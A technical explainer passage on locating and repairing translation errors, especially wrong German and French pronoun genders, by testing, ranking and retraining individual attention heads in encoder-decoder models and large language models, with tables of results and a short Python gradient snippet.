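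If a patch has no effect, other heads may be supplying the same faulty information. The error may also arise earlier, for example in the encoder, where patching a decoder head can't correct it.

Patching keeps the attention within a range the model produces by itself, whereas setting a weight to 0.99 may not. But patching requires pairs of closely matched sentences and can't show what would happen if the head attended more strongly than it ever does. Patching usually takes fewer runs than a full set of attention modifications, though finding the pairs takes more human work.

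### Redundant heads and chance findings

Testing a single head can fail to reveal its role because another head does the same job. In the language model EuroLLM 1.7B, Maka and colleagues found a head that attended strongly to the verb that an auxiliary such as "do" stands for. Lowering its attention to that verb did not significantly reduce accuracy. They suspect that other heads compensated, but they did not disable those heads together to check.

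Testing heads in pairs or small groups can reveal redundancy. If disabling either of two heads lowers accuracy by 0.2 percentage points but disabling both lowers it by 5, each can largely replace the other. Opus-MT alone has 10,296 possible pairs, so it makes sense to start with heads that attend to the same link.

Redundancy also matters for improvements. Mąka and colleagues define the overlap as the part of the separate gains that disappears when they change the heads together:

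$$\text{overlap}=\frac{\text{sum of separate gains}-\text{joint gain}}{\text{sum of separate gains}}$$

If two heads improve accuracy by 2 and 3 points separately and by 4 points together, the overlap is 20%. The overlap was below 30% in all the models tested, so the heads' contributions were mostly complementary.

Running many tests can produce false positives. Of the 480 tests for 240 head-relation pairs and two values of $C$, about 24 would pass the usual 5% significance level by chance even if no head had an effect. Maka and colleagues counted an improvement only if the new accuracy was above the 99% confidence interval for the unmodified model's accuracy. With 2,400 sentences and an accuracy of about 81%, the improvement had to be at least 2 percentage points.

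That interval does not account for both versions of the model translating the same sentences. Counting the sentences that changed gives a more sensitive test. Suppose that a modification corrects 60 of the 2,400 sentences and spoils 22. The net gain is 1.6 points, which is inside the interval. But if the modification were equally likely to correct or spoil a sentence, the two counts should be about equal, and their difference would have a standard error of about $\sqrt{60+22}\approx 9.1$. The difference of 38 is 4.2 standard errors. The threshold of 3.6 standard errors for a search through 144 heads rises to about 3.9 for 480 tests, so this head would pass.

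The heads that pass should then go through the same test on the reserved sentences. With only five heads left, the threshold falls to about 2.6 standard errors.

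## Wrong pronouns traced to individual heads and repaired

The German translation of "it" in "I bought a lamp. It was expensive." depends on the grammatical gender of the German word for "lamp". "Lampe" is feminine, so the second sentence should begin with "Sie". It would begin with "Er" for a table ("Tisch", masculine) and "Es" for a book ("Buch", neuter). A model that receives only the second sentence lacks the information to choose. Mąka and colleagues supplied the earlier sentence and measured how often the models still chose the wrong pronoun. They then traced the choice to individual attention heads and retrained some of them.

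### The models before the repair

Opus-MT English-German and the 600-million-parameter NLLB-200 normally translate one sentence at a time. To adapt them, Mąka and colleagues continued training them on transcribed talks, placing earlier sentences before the current one in both languages, with a separator token in between. They trained two versions of Opus-MT, one with up to one earlier sentence and the other with up to three. They trained a single version of NLLB-200 on German and French together, with up to one earlier sentence.

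The table shows how often each model scored the correct pronoun above the wrong ones on the contrastive test sets ContraPro (German) and LCPT (French).

| Model | Earlier sentences | German | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus-MT | 0 | 81.46% | – |
| Opus-MT | 1 | 78.35% | – |
| Opus-MT | 3 | 79.08% | – |
| NLLB-200 | 0 | 80.88% | 95.02% |
| NLLB-200 | 1 | 77.95% | 91.89% |

The rows with no earlier sentences cover only the examples in which the noun and pronoun are in the same sentence. The other rows cover the full test sets, so the two groups are not comparable.

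With one earlier sentence, Opus-MT receives the noun in 9,475 of the 12,000 German examples. If it always chose correctly in these and guessed among three pronouns in the rest, its accuracy would be about 86%. Its actual accuracy is 78.35%, so missing context can't explain many of its errors. Supplying three earlier sentences adds the noun in another 2,083 examples, but the model gets only about 88 more right. The information is often available to the model without affecting its choice, so attention is a reasonable place to look.

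### Five links between pronoun and noun

Information about the lamp's gender can reach the German pronoun by several routes. Mąka and colleagues measured five links in every head of the relevant type:

| Link | Type of attention |
|---|---|
| "it" to "lamp" | Encoder self-attention |
| "Sie" to "lamp" | Cross-attention |
| "Sie" to "it" | Cross-attention |
| "Sie" to "Lampe", at the position that predicts it | Decoder self-attention |
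| "Sie" to "Lampe", at the position that receives it as input | Decoder self-attention |

The last two links go to neighbouring columns of the attention map. In "Ich habe eine Lampe gekauft", the decoder predicts "Lampe" at the position where its input is "eine", and receives "Lampe" as input one position later. The columns are labelled with the decoder's input tokens, so the fourth link appears as attention to "eine", and an inspector could easily dismiss it as attention to just an article.

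That position is useful because, in the upper layers, its vector already contains information about the word the model is about to write. A simpler reason may be that "eine" itself shows that the noun is feminine. The measurements don't distinguish between the two explanations.

When a noun or pronoun was split into several tokens, Mąka and colleagues recorded the largest single attention weight between any of their tokens. This works for ranking heads, but it understates the total attention to a long noun.

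### What the maps suggested and what the tests showed

Most heads in Opus-MT gave little weight to any of the five links. A few stood out, and someone with only the attention maps would probably have started with those. Mąka and colleagues also forced each head's weight on each link down to 0.01 and up to 0.99, using the formula from the previous section. The table lists the most instructive heads, each labeled by type of attention (e, c or d), layer and head.

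| Head | Link | Normal weight | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| c-3-3, c-5-3, c-5-4, c-6-1 | "Sie" to "it" | High | Little or none |
| c-5-2 | "Sie" to "it" | High | Small |
| c-5-1 | "Sie" to "it" | High | Gains 2.4 to 2.8 points at 0.99 |
| c-5-8 | "Sie" to "lamp" | Low | Gains at 0.99 |
| e-6-1 | "it" to "lamp" | High | Loses at 0.01; gains 1.6 points at 0.99 with three earlier sentences |
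| e-2-8 | "it" to "lamp" | Low | Gains up to 2 points at 0.99 |
| d-6-4 | "Sie" to "Lampe" as predicted | High | Loses over 10 points at 0.01; gains 5.2 to 7.2 at 0.99 |

Four of the six cross-attention heads that attended to "it" made no noticeable difference. Late cross-attention heads usually point to the source word the model is about to translate, so they would point to "it" whether the next word is "Sie", "Er" or "Es". Their maps look relevant because they connect the two pronouns, but the English pronoun alone doesn't give the gender.

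The two exceptions, c-5-1 and to a lesser extent c-5-2, may depend on information about "lamp" that the encoder has already added to the vector for "it". Head e-6-1, the only encoder head with a high weight on the link between the two words, could supply that information. This route is plausible, but the tests changed the links separately and didn't follow information from one head to the next.

An inspector relying on the maps would also have skipped e-2-8, which normally gives the noun little weight but improved accuracy when forced to attend to it.

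Head d-6-4 is the clearest case. Of all the heads, its weight on the noun correlated most strongly with correct pronoun choices, above 0.3 in all three versions of Opus-MT. Lowering the weight made the model choose the wrong pronoun more often, and raising it corrected many errors. In the version with one earlier sentence, Mąka and colleagues also tried weights of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. For this head and the others, accuracy changed steadily in one direction as the weight rose, so the gains did not depend on one extreme setting.

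Disabling heads caused about the same losses as lowering the relevant link to 0.01, so the losses are unlikely to be a side effect of either method.

Even so, d-6-4 explains only part of the problem. Forcing its weight to 0.99 reduced errors by 24% to 34%, depending on the version. The remaining errors must have other causes, such as missing context, other heads or a strong general preference for one pronoun.

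### Six categories of head

Mąka and colleagues named each of the six combinations of attention and response in the previous section. "Negatively responsive" means a loss at 0.01, "positively responsive" means a gain at 0.99, and "fully responsive" means both. The right-hand column adds what each category implies for planning a repair.

| Category | Implication for a repair |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant | Ignore the head for this error |
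| Attending and fully responsive | Retrain it first |
| Attending and negatively responsive | Preserve it when pruning or retraining, since the model relies on it |
| Attending and positively responsive | Retrain it, and check the sentences where its weight is low |
| Attending and non-responsive | Ignore it, however convincing its map looks |
| Non-attending and positively responsive | Consider it for retraining, but don't report it as the cause |

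In Opus-MT, d-6-4 is fully responsive, c-6-1 attends without responding, and e-2-8 responds without attending. The same head can be in different categories for different links, and its category can also change between versions of a model. Head e-6-1 was only negatively responsive in two versions of Opus-MT but fully responsive in the version that uses three earlier sentences as context.

### NLLB-200 and French

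The larger model behaved similarly in German. Several cross-attention heads connected the two pronouns with little effect on accuracy, and the only encoder head that attended to the noun, e-12-4, did not respond at all. The influential heads were again in the upper decoder layers:

- d-10-3 attended moderately to the noun at the position that predicts it, and gained almost 3 points when Mąka and colleagues raised its weight.
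- d-9-9 attended to the noun as input and had the highest correlation in the model. Lowering its weight reduced accuracy, but raising it brought no gain.
- d-9-12 attended to the noun at both positions, although the predicted position brought the larger gain, about 3 points.
- d-10-6 attended to neither, yet forcing it to do so improved accuracy by 2 points without earlier sentences and 3 points with one.

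Mąka and colleagues suggest that the useful heads come so late in the model because it has to determine that the next word is a pronoun before a head can match it with a noun.

In French, the model chooses between "il" and "elle", or "ils" and "elles" in the plural. Its accuracy started at 91.89%, which left less room for improvement than in German, and changing single heads had smaller effects. Four encoder heads attended from the English pronoun to its noun, compared with one in German, but changing them had no effect. A researcher who judged by the attention maps might have concluded that the encoder contributed more to pronoun choice in French, which the tests don't support.

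Eight heads, including d-9-12 and d-8-5, behaved similarly in both languages. A repair in one language might therefore carry over to the other, but it could also cause harm there. Both translation directions here start from English, which may partly explain the similarity. Zhang and colleagues found an encoder head whose role differed between English-German and German-English.

### Retraining one head

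Forcing an attention weight to 0.99 is a test that requires knowing where the noun is. A translation system in normal use doesn't have this information, so the head has to learn to find the noun.

Mąka and colleagues trained only the parameters that produce the head's queries and keys, which in Opus-MT are about 65,000 parameters, or roughly 0.1% of the model. They froze everything else. Because the value vectors stayed the same, training changed which tokens the head takes information from, but not what it takes from each.

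The training target for each pronoun row combines two kinds of scores:

$$\hat H_{ij}=\begin{cases}\tilde H_{ij} & \text{if } j \text{ is a token of the noun}\\[2pt] \bar H_{ij} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$\tilde H_{ij}$ is the score that would give the noun a total weight of 0.99, and $\bar H_{ij}$ is the score from a frozen copy of the original model. The loss is the mean squared difference between the head's scores and these targets. In the "maison rouge" example, raising the end token's weight to 0.99 gave target scores of 2, 1 and 6.91. The untrained head has scores of 2, 1 and 0, so its loss is $6.91^2/3$, or about 15.9. The frozen scores penalize changes to the other tokens' scores, which limits damage elsewhere. Mąka and colleagues also tried comparing the weights after the softmax, but BLEU fell slightly.

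For training, they used the ctxPro rules to find 8,347 pronouns and their nouns in the German part of the transcribed talks, so no human had to mark them. ContraPro comes from film and television subtitles, so any improvement on it had to carry over from talks to subtitles.

They retrained one head at a time. The table gives ContraPro accuracy in percent, first with the weight forced to 0.99 and then after retraining.

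| Head | No earlier sentence: forced | Retrained | One: forced | Retrained | Three: forced | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 81.46 | – | 78.35 | – | 79.08 |
| d-6-4 | 87.17 | 86.42 | 83.53 | 82.08 | 86.28 | 82.04 |
| d-6-6 | 84.67 | 84.08 | 81.18 | 80.01 | 82.68 | 80.18 |
| d-6-7 | 84.46 | 84.25 | 81.24 | 80.69 | 82.72 | 80.94 |
| c-5-1 | 84.21 | 83.75 | 80.78 | 80.68 | 81.64 | 81.23 |

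Retraining head d-6-4 in the model without earlier sentences gave the largest gain, 4.96 points, and removed about a quarter of that model's errors. With one earlier sentence, retraining the same head gained 3.73 points.

Retraining d-6-4 kept 87% of the forced gain in the model without earlier sentences, 72% with one and 41% with three. Mąka and colleagues suggest that either the training data contained few nouns two or more sentences away, or the vectors reaching the head did not contain enough information for it to find a distant noun. The results for c-5-1 suggest that distance matters. Its link goes to "it", which is always in the current sentence, and retraining the head kept 84% of the forced gain even with three earlier sentences. Adding training examples with distant nouns would be a sensible first step towards improving the other heads.

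On the test talks, BLEU fell by at most 0.11 in the model given no earlier sentences and rose slightly in the model given one. This rules out serious general damage to translation quality, but BLEU would miss a small number of new pronoun errors, as it does the old ones.

Some pronouns refer to no noun, as in "It is raining", which is always "Es regnet" in German. Training a head to attend more strongly to nouns could make the model mistranslate such sentences, so a separate test should include them. Names of people, plural pronouns and the polite "Sie" are also worth checking.

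Retraining several heads together might improve pronoun translation further. When Mąka and colleagues forced pairs of heads to attend, the overlap between their gains was typically below 20% in German. But they did not retrain the heads together, so it is uncertain whether the gains would add up in a retrained model. Mąka and colleagues have since extended the search for such heads to language models.

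### How far the repair carries over to real translation

The accuracy figures have the usual limits of contrastive tests, because the models only ranked finished translations and received the correct German version of the earlier sentences. In normal use, the model might have translated "lamp" as "Licht", which is neuter and agrees with "Es". The influential decoder heads draw on this earlier German text, so if it contains a mistake, a head that attends to it more strongly may repeat the mistake in the pronoun.

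The result is also somewhat optimistic because the researchers measured the repair on ContraPro after using the same test set to find responsive heads and to choose the learning rate and training checkpoint by BLEU. The gain from d-6-4 is too large and too consistent across versions to be due to chance. For weaker heads, testing on a held-out part of the data would give a more reliable estimate.

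A practical check is to have the original and the repaired model each translate the same whole documents, using its own earlier output as context. Someone who knows German can then compare only the sentences where the pronouns differ.

### Training attention on words that translators chose

Instead of changing one head, developers can train the whole model and add a penalty when its attention misses certain words. Earlier researchers took those words from word alignments, while Yin, Fernandes and colleagues (2021) used words supplied by translators in *Do Context-Aware Translation Models Pay the Right Attention?*

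Twenty freelance translators chose between two French versions of an English sentence and highlighted the words that helped them decide. In one example, "Have we got her report?" comes before "Yes, it's in the infirmary already". "It" should be translated as "il", because "rapport" (report) is masculine, but a model with ordinary training wrote "elle". A model trained on the highlighted words wrote "il", though it also translated "infirmary" as "hospital".

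The translators chose correctly in 78.4% of cases without context. One earlier English sentence raised this to 90.6%, and one earlier French sentence to 93.0%. The French sentence shows the gender that English leaves out. The larger gain from French is consistent with the strong effect of decoder self-attention in Mąka and colleagues' models.

The ordinary model's attention followed a different pattern. Its best encoder head gave 0.61 of its attention to the highlighted words, while its best decoder self-attention head gave them only 0.10. To bring attention closer to the translators' choices, Yin and colleagues added a term to the training loss:

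$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{translation}}+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\alpha_{\text{human}}\,\|\,\alpha_{\text{model}}\right)$$

$\alpha_{\text{human}}$ divides the attention equally among the highlighted words, $\alpha_{\text{model}}$ is the model's attention from the pronoun, and KL measures how far the second distribution departs from the first. $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The paper prints a minus sign before $\lambda$, which would reward disagreement if the term were added to a loss. The data were 16 million subtitle pairs for translation and 11,471 annotated examples for attention.

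The table compares ordinary training with two forms of supervision. The F-score measures how well the pronouns in free translations match those in the references, where 1 is a perfect match. The two tests on the right are contrastive.

| Training | BLEU | Pronoun F-score | Pronoun test, 4,015 examples | Word-sense test, 200 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.5 | 0.36 | 90.0% | 55.0% |
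| Supervised from the start | 33.9 | 0.42 | 91.1% | 56.0% |
| Supervised after ordinary training | 32.3 | 0.48 | 90.6% | 52.5% |

Both forms improved pronouns in free translation, which Mąka and colleagues did not measure. The version that translated pronouns best lost 1.2 BLEU, while retraining a single head left BLEU almost unchanged. Teaching the model where to look for a pronoun's gender did not significantly improve its translation of ambiguous words in either form.

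Yin and colleagues then hid the highlighted words to test whether the models depended on them. The ordinary model's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 75.1%, about as much as when they hid random words. In the model supervised after ordinary training, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 55.0%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Hiding random words lowered that model's accuracy by only 6.3 points. This is better evidence than a more convincing attention map because it shows that the supervised model used the highlighted words to choose the pronoun.

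The most useful type of attention to change differed between the two studies. In Mąka and colleagues' German models, it was decoder self-attention. When Yin and colleagues supervised one type at a time from the start of training, encoder self-attention gave 91.3% on the larger pronoun test and decoder self-attention gave 88.9%. The results don't directly contradict each other, because Yin and colleagues trained whole models for French and used translators' highlights. Still, the difference suggests that someone repairing another model should test all three types.

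Yin and colleagues also tested each model with its own earlier translations as context. The ordinary model's BLEU score fell from 33.5 to 29.0, and the score of the model supervised from the start fell from 33.9 to 30.2. These scores cover all words, not just pronouns, but the drop shows that results with correct context can overstate performance in normal use.

A more extensive option is to change the architecture. Tang and Hardmeier (2024) gave the decoder an additional attention module that draws only on source words a pronoun could refer to. This change requires identifying those words and training new parameters, whereas retraining a head keeps the existing structure.

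### Repairing the data or the translations

Some errors are easier to repair without changing attention. If a system copies source sentences into its output, Rikters recommends removing training pairs whose source and target are identical. He says this "should help" but reports no experiment. In one of his examples, a system returned an English sentence with only "they" replaced by "it". A filter for exact matches would miss a training pair like that, so near-identical pairs are worth reviewing too. Names, product codes and short headings should stay in the data, since they often remain the same in a correct translation.

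Bérard and colleagues' sentence-length filter removed most of their system's hallucinations, which is firmer evidence that cleaning data can work. Wrong pronouns often call for adding data instead, because ordinary training data contain few sentences that require context. *You Are What You Train* (2025) tested this explanation by controlling the share of such sentences in training sets, and found that their scarcity was strongly associated with the models' performance. A developer can therefore add more examples with "er" and "sie" before retraining any head, though this requires training the model on a larger scale.

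Corrections to a finished translation can also serve as training data. In the system that Munz and colleagues built, fewer than five corrections were enough to fix the translation of "MÜ", but that abbreviation had the same correct translation throughout, so the model could learn it from a few examples.

Five corrections from "es" to "sie" would be riskier. The model could learn to write "sie" more often without learning to check the noun, and then make new mistakes with tables and books. Corrections for pronouns need examples of all three genders, including sentences where the original pronoun was right.

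## Finding the relevant heads in a large language model

Mąka and colleagues could test every head in Opus-MT because it has only 144. EuroLLM 9B, a multilingual language model, has 1,344 heads, and each one can link the translation to the source, the context or its own earlier words. Testing every combination of head and type of link on ContraPro would take one high-end graphics processor about eight months. With a language model, a program therefore first ranks all the heads by their likely effect on the error, and a person then looks at the maps of only the top few.

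### Why the maps are harder to read

A decoder-only model has no cross-attention, so each row of attention weights is divided among the source words, the instructions, the formatting and the translation so far. Fuxa and Macháček (2026), in *AlignAtt4LLM*, measured these shares in Gemma-4 E4B, a small language model that they used to translate live speech. They selected eight heads per language pair that were especially good at pointing to the source word being translated. Across 78 test prompts, even these heads gave the source only 17% of their attention on average, while 81% went to the rest of the prompt, including the translation so far, and 2% to newly drafted words. A source-word cell with a weight of 0.10 can therefore be the most informative in its row, but it would look almost blank on a colour scale from 0 to 1, so the source columns need their own scale.

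Averaging attention is even less useful in large language models than in encoder-decoder models. *Salute the Classic* (2024) shows a fine-tuned language model's attention, averaged over its 32 layers, for the German sentence "Heute gehe ich in den Park" ("Today, I'm going to the park"). Every English token tended to attend to the same German word, "in". The paper links this to an earlier finding that language models gather information from many tokens into one.

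Fuxa and Macháček used vLLM, a fast inference program that, like FlashAttention, never stores the full grid of attention weights. For the selected heads, they saved the queries of the new tokens and the keys of all tokens, then recalculated only the weights from the translation to the source. They needed the keys of the whole prompt because the softmax sums over every token. The recalculated weights match those in the running model apart from rounding, so this method also works for errors that appear only in a deployed system.

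### Heads that point to the source word

The simplest ranking scores each head by how well it aligns words. For each target word, a program checks whether the head gives its largest weight to the corresponding source word. In *Token Alignment Heads*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) found a small number of heads that align words this way in every language model they studied, and these were largely the same heads across language pairs. Removing them sharply reduced translation quality, while removing other heads at random had little effect.

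Fuxa and Macháček used the same score to choose their eight heads, with another language model supplying the word pairs. Most of the chosen heads were in the later layers, much like the cross-attention heads that point to the next source word in encoder-decoder models. The chosen heads are useful for checking which source word a wrong translation came from, but they are less likely to explain why the model chose the wrong gender or language, since a head can point to the right word in both cases.

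### Heads that matter for translating single words

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, ranked heads by their effect on the output instead. They used words that form a single token, including 139 Chinese words, mostly nouns, so that each example had one clear answer. A typical prompt gives the English word "cloud" followed by the Chinese name for the Chinese language, and the model has to continue with the Chinese word for "cloud". They kept only the examples that the model translated correctly.

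Their method, path patching, is a variant of activation patching:

1. Run the normal prompt and save the output of every head.
2. Run a counterfactual prompt that no longer asks for a translation, for example with "Nothing" in place of the target language, and save the outputs again.
3. Run the normal prompt once more with one head's output taken from the counterfactual run. Hold all the other heads at their saved values, so that they cannot react to the change.
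4. Measure the relative change in the logit of the correct word, which is its score before the softmax, and average this over the examples.

A head counted as crucial if the logit changed by more than 1%. Fewer than 5% of the heads were crucial, which is at most 51 of the 1,024 in Llama-2 7B. Most were in layers 12 to 20 or in the last two layers. Translation directions with the same source or target language shared more than 60% of their crucial heads. Disabling the crucial heads one after another greatly reduced accuracy in English-Chinese word translation, whereas disabling random heads changed it by no more than about 2%.

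Only after this ranking did Zhang and colleagues look at attention maps. They examined the row at the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the translation, and took the value vectors into account. The crucial heads had three kinds of map:

- **Source heads** concentrate on the word to be translated.
- **Indicator heads** have narrow peaks on tokens that show what the task is, such as the name of a language or a colon.
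- **Positional heads** attend to neighbouring tokens according to the description in the paper, although their measured averages are spread evenly over the prompt.

Given this division, it makes sense to check the indicator heads first if the model writes in the wrong language, since one may have failed to attend to the language name, and the source heads first if it translates the wrong word. Zhang and colleagues did not test either idea on actual errors, and a prompt with one noun can't reveal heads that handle pronouns, agreement or word order.

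Feed-forward networks, which have no attention maps, also had large effects. Patching the one in the last layer changed the correct word's logit by up to 70%.

Further training can change which heads are crucial. The set changed considerably after Zhang and colleagues continued general pre-training of a model on a billion tokens of text, but hardly at all after they fine-tuned it on translations. A list of heads from a base model may therefore still apply to a version fine-tuned for translation, but not to one with additional pre-training.

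Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned only the crucial heads of Llama-2 7B on translations of full sentences. The table shows BLEU scores and percent accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Part of the model trained | Chinese-English | German-English | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6 | 24.8 | 45.9 |
| All parameters | 20.4 | 35.4 | 42.6 |
| Crucial heads | 21.3 | 37.1 | 46.0 |
| Random parts of the same size | 16.9 | 32.5 | 45.9 |

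Training the crucial heads worked slightly better than training the whole model, and it preserved general knowledge. It is unclear from the paper's tables whether this comparison used 64 or 128 heads, but in a separate test, training more than 64 brought no further gain. From German to English, training the random parts as a control achieved 7.7 of the 12.3 points gained with the crucial heads. Much of that gain therefore had little to do with finding the right heads. From Chinese to English, the control achieved only 1.3 of 5.7 points.

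### Separating the language from the meaning

Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, extended the search to whole sentences and divided the task in two: writing in the requested language and preserving the meaning. They showed each model five example translations followed by a new sentence, with no instructions, so the model had to infer the task from the examples. They then corrupted the examples in two ways:

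- To find **language heads**, they replaced the translations with correct ones in a mixture of other languages. The examples still preserved the meaning but no longer showed which language to write.
- To find **translation heads**, they replaced the translations with unrelated sentences in the right language. The examples still showed the language but no longer that the meaning should stay the same.

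They ran the corrupted prompt and replaced one head's output with its average from runs with intact examples. The head's score is the resulting change in the log-probability of the correct token $y$:

$$\Delta=\log p(y\mid \text{corrupted prompt, head restored})-\log p(y\mid \text{corrupted prompt})$$

If restoring a head raises the probability of the right token from 0.10 to 0.20, its score is $\log 2$, or about 0.69.

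A sentence has many tokens, so the researchers also had to decide where to measure. They gave the model the correct translation up to each position and chose the position where its predictions differed most between the intact and corrupted prompts. Measuring at the first token of the translation often identified the same top heads, which makes sense for language heads because one word usually reveals the language. This is a reasonable shortcut for larger models, but results for smaller models depended more on the position.

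For both parts of the task, only 5 to 10 heads stood out, fewer than 1% of the total, and they were largely the same in all 20 translation directions. The two groups were mostly separate. In Gemma-3 12B, the top 5% of language heads and the top 5% of translation heads had a Jaccard index (the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in either) of 0.13. About 23% of the heads in each group therefore also belonged to the other, compared with about 5% for two random groups of this size.

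Next, Lasnier and colleagues disabled the heads in Gemma-3 12B and gave the model an ordinary instruction to translate. Disabling just 1% of the language or translation heads was enough to cause distinct errors, unlike disabling random heads:

| Heads disabled | From English into another language | From another language into English |
|---|---|---|
| Language heads | Wrong language, with several languages mixed in one sentence | Still English, with a gradual loss of quality |
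| Translation heads | Source text repeated, or a poor translation | Still English, with a sharp loss of quality |

Lasnier and colleagues attribute the difference between directions to the large share of English in the training data. English is the model's default, and the model needs the language heads to write in any other language. The language heads are therefore a natural place to start when a model answers in English instead of the requested language, and the translation heads when it copies the source without translating it. But Lasnier and colleagues produced these errors by disabling heads completely. They did not check whether the same heads behave unusually when an intact model makes such mistakes, so the comparison of errors with controls is still necessary.

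They also tested whether the heads alone could make the model translate. They gave the model a sentence without any instruction and added the heads' average outputs from earlier translations to its internal vectors at every step, a technique called steering. Steering 1% of the language heads and 1% of the translation heads in Gemma-3 12B worked at least as well as an explicit instruction. For translation from English, steering achieved an average BLEU score of 34.9, compared with 37.5 for a prompt with five examples.

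When only the translation heads were steered, the model sometimes translated an English sentence accurately into Chinese or Spanish instead of French. When only the language heads were steered, it wrote French but sometimes answered just "Vrai" ("True") instead of translating the sentence. The separation was again incomplete, because steering the language heads alone gave a proper French translation in three of the five published examples.

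The vectors from the translation heads also worked for other language pairs, except when the target was a language the model handles poorly, such as Wolof. The vectors from the language heads were specific to the target language. For example, the vocabulary tokens closest to the French vector included "French", "Quebec" and "France".

*Mitigating the Language Mismatch and Repetition Issues in LLM-based Machine Translation* (2024), an earlier study by Wang, Li and colleagues, started from real errors. It located heads and feed-forward neurons linked to output in the wrong language and to repetition. Editing all of these components either helped little or lowered translation quality. Editing only those found in several language settings reduced both errors and, in most settings, improved quality. Lasnier and colleagues describe the gains as limited or inconsistent. Even so, comparing lists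 from several languages is a simple way to remove heads that appear in one dataset's list only by chance.

### Why different searches find different heads

Lasnier and colleagues repeated their search on Llama-2 7B to compare their results with earlier ones. Four of the five most important heads in the word-translation study by Zhang and colleagues were language heads. This is plausible because many of the counterfactual prompts in that study removed the name of the target language. But the most important head in that study, head 8 in layer 31, had almost no effect in the new test. Three of the top five heads from Wang and colleagues were among the main translation heads. None of the alignment heads that Liu and colleagues identified in a small Qwen model appeared on either list.

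A ranking therefore depends heavily on what the comparison changes. A search that removes the target language finds heads that determine the output language and could easily miss the head responsible for a wrong pronoun. For a specific error, the two alternatives should differ only in the choice the model gets wrong, as in a contrastive test set.

### Ranking heads by gradients

Maka and colleagues based their ranking on this kind of contrast. They wanted to find heads where stronger attention to a particular word would improve accuracy. Attention modification can test this directly, but only for one link in one head at a time. Their method first estimates the effect for all links, then runs the slow test only on the most promising ones.

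Take the pronoun in "I bought a lamp. It was expensive." The estimate begins with the max-margin loss, which measures how far the model is from preferring the right word:

$$\mathcal{L}=\max\left(0,\;\mu-P(\text{right word})+\max_i P(\text{wrong word}_i)\right)$$

$\mu$ is the margin by which the right word should beat its most probable alternative. Maka and colleagues set it to 0, so the loss is zero whenever the model already gives the right word a higher probability than that alternative. For a word of several tokens, $P$ is the lowest of the tokens' probabilities.

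1. **Calculate the loss.** Suppose that the model gives "Sie" a probability of 0.30, "Er" 0.10 and "Es" 0.45. "Es" is the strongest wrong word, so the loss is $0.45-0.30=0.15$.
2. **Find the gradient for each attention weight.** Suppose that one head gives "Lampe" a weight of 0.20 in the row that predicts the pronoun, and that a weight of 0.21 would reduce the loss to 0.146. The gradient is $-0.004/0.01=-0.4$. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives this number for every weight in every head at once.
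3. **Reverse the sign.** The head now scores 0.4 for this sentence, and a positive score means that more attention to "Lampe" should help. If the noun or pronoun has several tokens, the highest score among their pairs counts.
4. **Average over the test set.** If the head scores 0.4 and 0.2 in two sentences and 0 in a third, which the model already gets right, its average is 0.2.
5. **Test the top of the list.** Maka and colleagues forced the weight to 0.99 for the 3% of head-relation pairs with the highest averages and measured the actual change in accuracy.

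The following lines calculate the scores for one sentence. They assume that `model` is a decoder-only model loaded with the "eager" implementation, that `prompt` ends just before the pronoun, and that each pronoun is a single token. `sie`, `er` and `es` hold the pronouns' token IDs, and `noun` is a list of the positions of "Lampe".

```python
result = model(**prompt, output_attentions=True)     # without torch.no_grad()
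p = result.logits[0, -1].float().softmax(dim=-1)
loss = torch.relu(torch.max(p[er], p[es]) - p[sie])

gradients = torch.autograd.grad(loss, result.attentions)
scores = torch.stack([(-g[0, :, -1][:, noun]).amax(dim=-1)
                      for g in gradients])           # one row per layer
```

The final test is necessary because a gradient only measures the effect of a very small change. When Maka and colleagues varied the weights of three heads between 0.01 and 0.99, the gradients for individual sentences changed direction, although the averages moved steadily. The gradient is also calculated as if each weight could rise alone, but raising one weight takes attention away from other tokens.

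To check the ranking, the researchers ran the full set of modifications on three small models and a reduced set on EuroLLM 9B. The table shows average precision, which is 1 if all the pairs that improve accuracy are at the top of the list. The log-likelihood loss, which ordinary training uses, depends only on the probability of the right word. The simple contrast subtracts that probability from the probability of the most likely wrong word. Unlike the max-margin loss, it also counts sentences that the model gets right.

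| Model and task | Log-likelihood | Simple contrast | Max-margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM 1.7B, German pronouns | 0.005 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| EuroLLM 9B, German pronouns | 0.001 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, German pronouns | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, German auxiliary verbs | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 1B, German pronouns | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.45 |

The log-likelihood loss probably gives poor results because it rewards changes that don't affect which word the model chooses. If the probability of the right word, "Sie", rises from 0.30 to 0.35 and that of "Es" rises from 0.45 to 0.50, the loss falls, but the model still writes "Es". Comparing the right word with a wrong one brings most of the improvement, and the margin adds less.

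Attention weights would have been a poor basis for the ranking. Among the pairs in EuroLLM 1.7B that improved accuracy, the average attention weight had a correlation of only 0.16 with the size of the improvement, compared with 0.65 for the gradients of a similar max-margin loss calculated over the whole sentence.

For EuroLLM 9B and the German pronouns, the method reduced the number of evaluations from 13,440 to about 400 and the computing time from 5,824 to 175 hours. Over all the models, the saving was more than 96%. The gradient step needs more memory than an ordinary evaluation: 58 gigabytes compared with 26 for EuroLLM 9B.

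### What the ranking found

The saving let Maka and colleagues examine 50 scenarios, each combining one of the four models, a target language (German, French, Polish or Russian, translated from English) and a type of error. The errors involved gender, formality, auxiliary verbs and noun inflection. The results for formality and inflection were not statistically significant, possibly because the test data don't mark the context words that determine the right form. The firmer conclusions therefore come from the 32 scenarios for gender and auxiliary verbs.

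Some heads helped with several tasks. In EuroLLM 1.7B, heads 18-6 and 18-14 (layer 18, heads 6 and 14) improved accuracy for different links, languages and types of error. Such heads are attractive targets for repair, but changing them is risky because a change intended for German pronouns may affect other choices. After changing one, it makes sense to test the other languages and error types it helps with.

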